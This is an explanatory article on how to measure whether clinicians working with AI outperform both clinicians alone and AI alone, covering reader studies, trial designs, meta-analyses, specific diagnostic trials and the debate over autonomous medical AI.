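According to the FDA's guidance on detection software, the clinical environment is difficult to duplicate in a laboratory. Some of the resulting errors affect performance equally with and without the AI, so they cancel out when the two are compared, but others change how much the AI helps.

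Readers who notice that every third patient has cancer will probably start to expect it and call more scans positive. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, prevalence affects how many more cancers readers find with AI and how many false alarms they avoid. In the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, 34% of the men had significant cancer, and readers using AI found about eight or nine more cancers and raised 22 fewer false alarms per 1,000 men. At a prevalence of 2%, the same improvement in sensitivity and specificity would mean one more cancer found for every 2,000 men and 33 fewer false alarms per 1,000.

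Most studies also withhold the patient's history. In the 2014 review, readers had no clinical information about individual patients in 37 of the 51 studies. In practice, a radiologist often knows about a patient's fever or previous cancer, while an image-reading AI often doesn't. Withholding the history removes this advantage and can make the AI look more useful than it is. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed chest X-ray studies in which radiologists gained less from AI when they had the history, though the differences were small compared with their margins of error.

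Memory probably makes the gain from AI look smaller, because a reader who remembers where the AI put a mark four weeks earlier will do better in the unaided session. This can only happen with cases the reader saw with AI first, so showing half the cases without AI first reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

The effects of having no patient and no queue are harder to predict. A mistake in a study harms nobody, so readers may be quicker to accept the AI's answer or to try overruling it. They can also read when they are rested and uninterrupted. A tired radiologist with 40 scans waiting might rely on the AI more, which would help when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

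### Simulated consultations

Simulated consultations can fill some of these gaps without involving real patients. An actor plays a patient from a script, as in many medical school examinations, and the clinician takes a history, consults the AI and decides what to do. Researchers can impose a time limit, add interruptions and record when the clinician looks at the output. Because they wrote the case, they know the right answer. They can also make the AI give a dangerously wrong recommendation, which would be unethical with a real patient.

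Consultations with actors playing patients suit decisions that depend on conversation, such as whether chest pain needs urgent investigation, better than they suit reading scans. Each consultation occupies a clinician and an actor for perhaps 15 minutes, which is expensive and limits a study to a few dozen scripts. The script writers also decide which clues to include, and an actor can't reproduce an abnormal heart sound or a patient's gradual decline over two days. A good result is a reason to go on to a trial, but it can't show how often the team will be right with the patients who come to the clinic.

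### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without AI. The patients are real, so the trial can measure delays, treatment and deaths as well as diagnoses, and clinicians work under their usual pressures. But if the disease is rare, the trial has to be very large. The FDA accepts that this can make a field test impractical.

The simplest option is to randomise patients. This quickly gives two comparable groups, but the same clinicians usually treat both, and what they learn from the AI can affect patients in the group without it, which is called contamination. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 6 points for the patients who have it, but clinicians also become 2 points more accurate without it because they have learned from its output. The trial will show a gain of 4 points. If their accuracy without AI instead falls by 2 points because they look less carefully,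 the trial will show a gain of 8.

When a trial randomises clinicians, each works either with AI or without it, so none can carry what they learn from the AI into their own unassisted cases. Clinicians may still discuss cases with colleagues in the other group, and a hospital patient may see clinicians from both groups. The number of clinicians limits the precision of the results, as the number of readers does in a reader study.

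Randomising whole hospitals reduces contamination between the AI and control groups the most. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient there adds less information. With m patients per hospital, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lying between hospitals, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. For 20 hospitals with 500 patients each and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 11, so the 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 900 randomised individually. Some trials switch hospitals to AI one at a time in a random order, so that each hospital can be compared with itself before the switch. Analysts then have to separate the effect of the AI from everything else that changed over those months.

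*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a review in which most randomised trials of AI in clinical practice took place at a single centre. A single-centre trial tests one workflow and one group of colleagues, so its result may not hold elsewhere, even with thousands of patients.

### What trial reports should contain

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI decision aid with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, how their performance changed with experience, and any changes to the software during the study.

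CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. They include the software's version, the expertise its users need, how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors. These details matter when measuring the team because two trials of the same algorithm can differ in who saw the output and what they were supposed to do with it.

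CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, but *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced that edition. The new edition has 30 items, seven of them new, according to a summary by the European clinical research network ECRIN (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). One of the new items covers which sites and providers were eligible. Researchers who use the 2020 extension have to fit its items into the new list. Neither AI guideline specifies the study design, so a trial can follow CONSORT-AI fully without comparing the team with the AI alone.

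### Comparing all three in one trial

Letting an AI decide alone about real patients is often unacceptable. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) shows how much researchers can learn about the AI alone from a trial in which a person makes every decision. The AI produces a recommendation for every case, and the trial randomizes whether the person sees it.

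The main obstacle is that the clinician's decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. For example, if an emergency doctor sends a patient home and the patient deteriorates, the mistake is visible, but if the doctor admits the patient, nobody learns whether they would have been fine at home.

For the gain over the clinician, randomisation solves it. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients:

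| | Sent home and stayed well | Sent home and deteriorated | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided clinician | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| Team | 612 | 28 | 360 |

Nobody knows how many admissions were unnecessary in either group. But chance formed the groups, so each should contain about the same number of patients who would have been fine at home. The team correctly sent home 42 more of them, so it must have admitted 42 fewer unnecessarily. It also made two fewer wrong discharges, for a total of 44 fewer errors, or 4.4 points. In general:

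change in harm = change in wrong discharges − ℓ × change in correct discharges

Here, ℓ is the harm of an unnecessary admission relative to that of a wrong discharge. If ℓ is 0.1, the team's improvement is equivalent to avoiding 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 wrong discharges per 1,000 patients.

The same trial gives only a range for the error rate of the AI alone. Suppose the unaided clinicians sent home 40 patients whom the AI would have admitted, and 10 of them deteriorated. The AI would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 30, which is 20 more errors than the clinicians made on these patients. The clinicians also admitted 50 patients whom the AI would have sent home, and we don't know how those patients would have done at home. The AI would have made 50 fewer errors than the clinicians on this group if all of them would have been fine, and 50 more if all would have deteriorated. The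 AI's overall error rate is therefore between 3 points lower and 7 points higher than the clinicians'.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains why the second group of patients helps narrow this range. Among patients the AI would have sent home, one group may reveal more of the good outcomes and the other more of the bad ones, so analysts can use the more informative group for each. The range is also narrower when people and the AI rarely disagree. Analysts need only the AI's recommendation for each case, so they can test systems that nobody used in the trial.

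Ben-Michael and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- Showing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. A doctor who tells a patient "the computer thinks you are high risk" may break this assumption, because the patient may come back sooner.
- Chance decides who gets the recommendation, or the records contain everything that influenced it.
- Every kind of patient could have ended up in either group.
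- Decisions in one case don't depend on whether the person saw the AI's advice in earlier cases. Contamination violates this.

They applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk-based recommendation in a random half of cases. To limit contamination between cases, they used only the 1,891 first arrests. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 24% when they had, but seeing it did not measurably change their error rate. The algorithm alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended or missed court. The researchers present these interim data as an illustration.

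Another limit of the method is that it scores a decision only by what would have happened without the intervention. So admitting a patient who would have deteriorated at home counts as correct even if the patient deteriorates just as badly in hospital.

### Redoing a sample of cases

Once every clinician in a hospital uses the AI, no unaided group remains for comparison. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing, or "replaying", a random subset of cases, some with the clinician alone and some with the AI alone. They study how to allocate a limited budget to establish whether the clinician-AI team outperforms both.

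The hospital starts with a pilot, a small set of cases handled in all three ways. The pilot data are used to build a model that predicts each baseline's score from recorded information about the case. For every later case, the estimated gain over one baseline is:

estimated gain = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m)

T is the team's score, and m is the model's prediction of the unaided clinician's score. The case has a probability q of being replayed, R is 1 if it is replayed and 0 if not, and Y is the score in the replay. Suppose the team was right (T = 1), m is 0.7 and q is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimate is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If a clinician replays the case and gets it wrong, the estimate is 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8, and if the clinician gets it right, it is 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2. The estimates for single replayed cases are this extreme because each replay has to represent five cases. Bad predictions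 make the average over many cases noisier but don't bias it.

The next step is to choose q for each case and each baseline:

q = √(λ × s / (η × d² × k))

Here s is the expected squared error of the prediction for that kind of case, k is the cost of the replay, and d is the pilot's estimate of how far the gain exceeds the required minimum. A case with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be replayed, and one that costs four times as much is half as likely. The weights λ for the two baselines add up to 1 and are set so that more of the budget goes to the comparison that is harder to settle, while η keeps total spending within the budget. Every q must be at least a set minimum above zero and at most 1. Khosravi and Huo prove that this rule minimises the difficulty of the harder comparison when the true values of s and d are known.

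The hospital then calculates a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for each gain by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the average gain. It concludes that the team beats both baselines only if both bounds exceed their required minimums. Because both must pass, the hospital doesn't need to correct for testing two gains. For example, if the team is really no better than the AI alone, a false claim requires the bound for the gain over the AI to exceed its minimum, which happens at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

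In simulations with 3,000 tasks, a pilot of 500 and about 1,200 replays, Khosravi and Huo compared the rule with Neyman allocation, a standard method that considers unpredictability and cost but ignores how close each gain is to its minimum. The figures show how often each method declared that the team beat both baselines:

| Simulated situation | Square-root rule | Neyman allocation | Even split |
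| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One comparison harder (true gains of 4 and 16 points) | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Comparisons balanced (4 points each) | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One harder, human replays cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| No true gain over the human | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

In the last row any such declaration is false, and all three methods stay below 5%. The rule does worse in the balanced case because it relies on the pilot's noisy estimates and puts money into the wrong comparison. When it used the true gains instead of the pilot's estimates, it reached 44.3%, about the same as Neyman allocation. The rule is therefore a good choice only when earlier evidence suggests that one gain is much closer to its minimum.

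No allocation can make up for a study that is too small. A further test based on real chest X-ray readings set the true gain over the AI at 0.01. Both bounds were above zero in only 9% of runs, even when all of the roughly 656 readings were replayed.

A hospital could only score a replay if it eventually learned the right diagnosis, which it may not for patients who never have a biopsy. The clinician who redoes the case must not have seen the AI's output and knows that the answer won't affect the patient, so replays have some of the same weaknesses as reader studies. The statistical guarantee also assumes independent cases. If the same two radiologists do all the replays, the hospital will only learn how its team compares with those two, however many cases they redo.

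## What measured teams have achieved

On average, people make better decisions with an AI system than without one, but worse decisions than the better of the two, person or AI, would have made alone. Hundreds of experiments in medicine and other fields support this. Most used past or invented cases. Two large trials with real patients have also had good results, but neither tested the AI alone.

### Experiments from many fields

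*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

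Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams outscored people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But the teams scored 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below.

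This shortfall may be slightly exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment probably also had some luck, which makes the baseline a little too high. Luck can't explain much of the gap when one of them is clearly stronger.

The average also combines losses and gains. Teams scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 above the people alone when the people were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying birds showed complementarity, scoring 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

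Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If each question had two possible answers and people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, participants would have settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for the hotel reviews and 86% for the birds. To outperform whichever of the person or the AI was more accurate alone, they needed to settle about 69% correctly for the reviews but only 61% for the birds. The participants who were weaker at their task therefore settled fewer disagreements correctly, even though they needed to settle more of them correctly to succeed.

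The type of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 below the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most research on diagnosis. They scored 0.19 above it when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

These experiments may underestimate what teams can achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave such feedback had somewhat better team results. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with complementarity when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback directly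 are needed to confirm this. A lack of feedback could plausibly limit teams in medicine too, where a radiologist may learn the biopsy result weeks later or never.

Vaccaro and colleagues have since automated their review in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams using generative AI outscored people alone by 0.53 but still fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

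The estimate of the shortfall uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Small studies also seem to report larger gains over people alone than large ones do, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

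### Syntheses of clinical studies

An analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that complementarity was less common than expected, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other. This comparison is across studies that may also have differed in their tasks and software. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a more direct test of workflow in a trial with 70 clinicians.

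A larger review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 (86%) had positive findings, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating that figure as a measure of effectiveness. "Positive" could refer to accuracy, speed or whether users accepted the system, so a study in which clinicians liked the software counts as much as one in which they found more cancers. A tiny improvement also counts as much as a large one.

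Their review is more useful as a record of what researchers have measured. Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI. Only 36 of these also reported how the AI performed alone, so we can't tell from the other 31 whether the team was better than the AI. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes.

The measured benefit of language models is smaller for doctors than figures from other fields would suggest. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations over physicians without a language model. An update that includes 42 studies published up to June 2026 puts the gain at 0.22 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better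 diagnoses* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, a physician with a language model would beat one without it about 56% of the time.

The benefit of AI may look small partly because physicians without it can often look things up. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without, and both groups could use their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it used little of its ability.

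The pooled estimate has hardly changed since the first version, although language models have improved greatly. Studies take a long time to appear, and many published in 2026 tested models from 2024, so the stable estimate doesn't mean that better models fail to help.

### Six settings with all three scores

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two reader studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. They divided the data into six settings with a total of 8,723 reads, each being one clinician's judgement of one case. For each case, they had the probability of disease estimated by the unaided clinician, the clinician-AI team and the AI alone.

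They scored these probabilities with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who says 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the disease and 0.36 if not. One who says 99% scores almost 1 if the patient has the disease but only 0.02 if not, so the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

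The table shows the average gains, with standard errors in brackets:

| Setting | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI | Reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays without the patient's history (design 2) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| Chest X-rays plus the patient's history (design 2) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| Chest X-rays without the patient's history (design 3) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
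| Chest X-rays plus the patient's history (design 3) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
| Melanoma with plain AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma with AI support and explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

The team scored higher than the clinician alone and lower than the AI alone in all six settings. Its gain over the clinician was statistically significant by a one-sided 95% test in four settings, but not in the two chest X-ray settings where radiologists had the patient's history. Its shortfall against the AI was significant by the same test in all six settings, although the result for melanoma with plain AI support would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

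The gains for chest X-rays are very small. An improvement of 0.0056 is like a radiologist raising the probability they give the correct answer from 80% to about 81.5%. The melanoma gain of 0.0836 is like raising it from 60% to 72%, which could change whether a doctor removes a mole.

The six-out-of-six result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the settings come from only two studies. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so seeing it earlier could have influenced a later answer.

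The scoring may favour the AI too. Clinicians rarely state numerical probabilities in their daily work, and the Brier score penalises poor calibration even when they make the right decision. For example, a clinician who always says they are 90% sure but is right only 75% of the time scores about 0.02 worse than an equally accurate one who says 75%. Most of the shortfalls in the table are about that size. Some of the AI's advantage could therefore come from better-calibrated probabilities, in which case the team might choose the right treatment as often as the AI would.

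### Two trials of diagnostic assistants

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses and further questions. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 voice consultations with patients simulated by the language model GPT-4o, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. Consultations were randomly assigned to take place with or without the assistant. Three other doctors, who didn't know which consultations had used AI, judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

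Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%). After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was right in 51% of consultations without AI and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with AI took about 35 seconds (11%) longer on average.

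The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to make doctors worse on the easiest, where accuracy fell by 8 points. Much of this pattern could be an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues graded difficulty. They used how often doctors got each case wrong without AI, and on average only three doctors had tried each case that way. A case that three doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it with or without help. The same problem affects the finding that weaker doctors gained more. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses.

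Several features of the study could have made the assistant look better. Doctors without it couldn't use any other diagnostic aid, although a real family doctor can look up symptoms. GPT-4o played the patient, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so the assistant may have been unusually good at interpreting the patient's descriptions of symptoms. The paper also lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

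The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it. It still matched 40% of the time when they couldn't, because doctors and the AI often make the same mistakes. The difference is not statistically clear. Trials that deliberately give wrong advice can measure the effect of seeing a wrong suggestion more directly.

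In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system certified for medical use in the EU. They randomly assigned 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway to use either the system or their usual information sources. Each physician diagnosed three cases of rare rheumatic disease based on published reports. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists.

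The first diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the AI system and 35.0% with the usual sources, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Each case took an average of 94 seconds with the system and 206 seconds without it.

The physicians also gave a diagnosis before using either type of help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the system and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual sources. Without the comparison group, the 11-point improvement would have seemed to come from the system, even though the usual sources worked just as well.

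This also helps explain why AI lengthened consultations in Madrid, where it gave doctors extra material to read, but shortened the work in ALLIANCE, where it replaced a search.

The two trials' accuracy results are more similar than their main results suggest. In ALLIANCE, physicians included the right answer among their three diagnoses in 49.2% of cases with the system and 39.2% without it. This 10-point difference matches the unadjusted difference in Madrid, but it was not statistically significant. With roughly 120 diagnoses in each group, the margin of error was at least 12 points either way, so the trial couldn't rule out a useful gain. Its three cases are also too few to represent rheumatology.

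Neither trial found complementarity. Prof. Valmed's first diagnosis was correct 33.3% of the time when it worked alone, the same rate as for physicians who used it. The Madrid trial's results were too imprecise to show whether physicians using the AI did better than the AI alone. Physicians who used the system in ALLIANCE also became overconfident. Their confidence in their diagnoses averaged 57%, far above their accuracy.

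### Teams caring for real patients

Few AI devices on the US market have a registered trial on patients. Breast screening has some of the best evidence, mostly from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Gommers and colleagues counted 82 interval cancers in its AI group and 93 in the standard double-reading group.

The rate of these cancers with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that condition, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced these cancers. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

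Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was therefore 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers probably grow slowly enough that the next screening round would have caught them in time. Others might never have caused harm. The trial would need longer follow-up to show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

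The trial assigned each woman to a screening method at random, so the method probably caused any difference too large to be luck. But two things changed together, since radiologists saw the AI's marks and most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and the trial measured only their combined effect. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much better radiologists with the AI did than the AI by itself, if they did better at all.

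CONCERN is an early warning system for hospital patients. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more comments, sometimes before the measurements look alarming. The system uses these patterns in the records to estimate the risk of deterioration and shows staff a colour-coded score. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use it or to continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

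The risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the units with the score, after adjustment, and stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. That increase could be how the system saved lives, rather than a failure, if staff recognised sick patients sooner and moved them.

Randomising whole units limited contamination and supports a causal conclusion about introducing the score on a ward. The design can't separate the value of the prediction from the effect of reminding staff to watch for deterioration, since staff knew whether their unit had the system. Giving some units a meaningless score could test that, but few hospitals would agree to it. There was also no AI-alone baseline to measure, because a risk score can't treat anyone. Such a baseline would need some automatic response, such as calling the emergency team whenever the score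 turned red.

A study from RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, reported in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 that mortality fell from 23.1% before AI was introduced to 18.6% after. The result is striking, but the study has a weaker design. If the AI caused the whole drop, it prevented about one death for every 22 patients.

Comparing mortality before and after a hospital introduces AI can't show that the AI reduced deaths without further evidence. Staffing, treatments and the mix of patients all change over time, and mortality may already have been falling. AI can also change which patients are counted. Suppose 231 of 1,000 patients with a serious condition die. The hospital then starts using AI and identifies 242 more patients with the condition, all mild cases who survive. Mortality falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although the same number of people die. A causal claim would be much stronger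 if it compared hospitals that introduced the system with hospitals that didn't, over the same months and with the same rules for counting patients.

### The argument for letting AI decide alone

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues say they think autonomous AI will probably soon outperform physicians who use AI in five fundamental cognitive tasks of medicine. Epocrates reports that they expect AI to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030. They acknowledge that insurers have no category for paying for care without a clinician, that regulation and liability law assume a supervising human, and that physical procedures will still need clinicians.

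Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in health care AI and was an early investor in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in this prediction. The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, has an opposing interest. It says AI should assist physicians and not replace them, and uses the term "augmented intelligence" to make that point.

The accuracy results mostly support the essay. The AI alone scored higher than the team in the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues and in all six settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed. Across fields, teams fall furthest behind the AI alone when the AI is better at the task than the human. As AI improves, it will outperform clinicians on more medical tasks, and they will find it harder to improve on its answers. These studies give little support to the general claim that a physician with AI makes better decisions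 than the AI alone.

However, the "AI alone" in an experiment usually depends on a lot of human work. In the Madrid study, the AI based its diagnoses on conversations in which a doctor had chosen the questions. Physicians who write case descriptions for studies select the relevant facts, and in a reader study someone has already decided that the patient needs a scan. These experiments measure only the last step, but an AI that replaced the clinician would have to do the earlier ones itself or rely on someone else to do them.

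Studies of a few hundred cases are a poor test of safety, because they may include none of the rare mistakes that matter most. MASAI and CONCERN were large enough to measure serious outcomes, but both kept clinicians in charge. Their results justify using AI with clinicians in those settings, but don't show what would happen without clinicians.

Thirteen of the papers in the review by Strong and colleagues hold that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. If a patient is harmed, it helps to have someone who must explain the decision and can be held to account. But a clinician who approves whatever the AI recommends adds little protection, and one who often overrules correct advice makes care worse. The case for keeping clinicians in charge is therefore strongest where they can detect serious mistakes or obtain information that the AI lacks.

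There is some evidence that clinicians still contribute to diagnosis even when AI is very good. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined clinicians' and language models' diagnoses of written cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*. This suggests that clinicians and AI systems make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep using clinicians' opinions. But the researchers combined the answers with a collective intelligence method, and no physician had the final say. Hospitals could use clinicians' knowledge this way without leaving the final decision to a clinician. Neither Emanuel and colleagues' "AI-alone" nor the medical association's assisted physician quite describes this option.

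## How the team performs when the AI is wrong

One reason to keep a clinician in charge is to catch the AI's mistakes. In a brief on AI and diagnostic safety, AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, points out that this depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. A team's average score reveals little about how well its clinician catches mistakes. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, only 5% of cases contain a mistake to catch, so the team can score well even if its clinician approves every wrong output.

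### How rare failures can cancel a larger benefit

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to help nurses decide which patients need urgent review by a doctor. In this invented example, 980 of every 1,000 outputs are helpful and 20 are misleading. With the helpful outputs, nurses request 49 fewer unnecessary reviews than they would without AI. Each of the 20 misleading outputs labels a deteriorating patient as low risk. Unaided nurses would miss 4 of these emergencies, but nurses with the AI miss 10.

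The team makes 43 fewer errors overall, so its accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the nurses' alone. But if missing an emergency does as much harm as ten unnecessary reviews, the six extra misses count as 60 and outweigh the 49 reviews avoided. In general:

net gain per case = (1 − f) × b − f × h × s

Here f is the share of outputs that are misleading (0.02), b is the number of errors prevented per helpful output (0.05), h is the number of extra errors per misleading output (0.3), and s is how many times worse those extra errors are. The net gain falls to zero when f reaches b / (b + h × s):

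| Harm of a missed emergency compared with an unnecessary review | Share of misleading outputs that cancels the benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 14.3% |
| 10 times as bad | 1.6% |
| 50 times as bad | 0.3% |

A reader study with 200 typical cases would include about four misleading outputs and, at these rates, about one extra missed emergency, which is far too few to estimate h. Estimating f and h separately is more practical. Researchers can estimate f by running the AI on thousands of past records, which takes no clinician time. To estimate h, they can run an experiment with many more misleading outputs than clinicians would normally see. But participants who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment could underestimate the harm.

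### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran an experiment of this kind with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it the next month in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers.

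Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants always saw a chart of the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The experiment compared four conditions:

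- no AI
- a prediction, shown as a percentage and a solid red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The quality of the AI's predictions varied from case to case. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

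These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose their unaided ratings averaged 7 for emergencies and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would leave participants slightly more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

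The annotations did little to protect participants from a bad prediction. Shown alone, they had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and performance dropped sharply even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Regulators ask whether users can interpret an AI's output, but these participants mostly followed the prediction even though they could have checked it.

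The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without it. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would therefore have suggested that the nurses could cover the AI's weaknesses. But its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those same cases. Follow-up analyses suggested that they couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI changed how participants assessed patients, and that participants were neither careless nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. That may be right, but the concern ratings are better evidence that participants' judgements changed than of why they changed.

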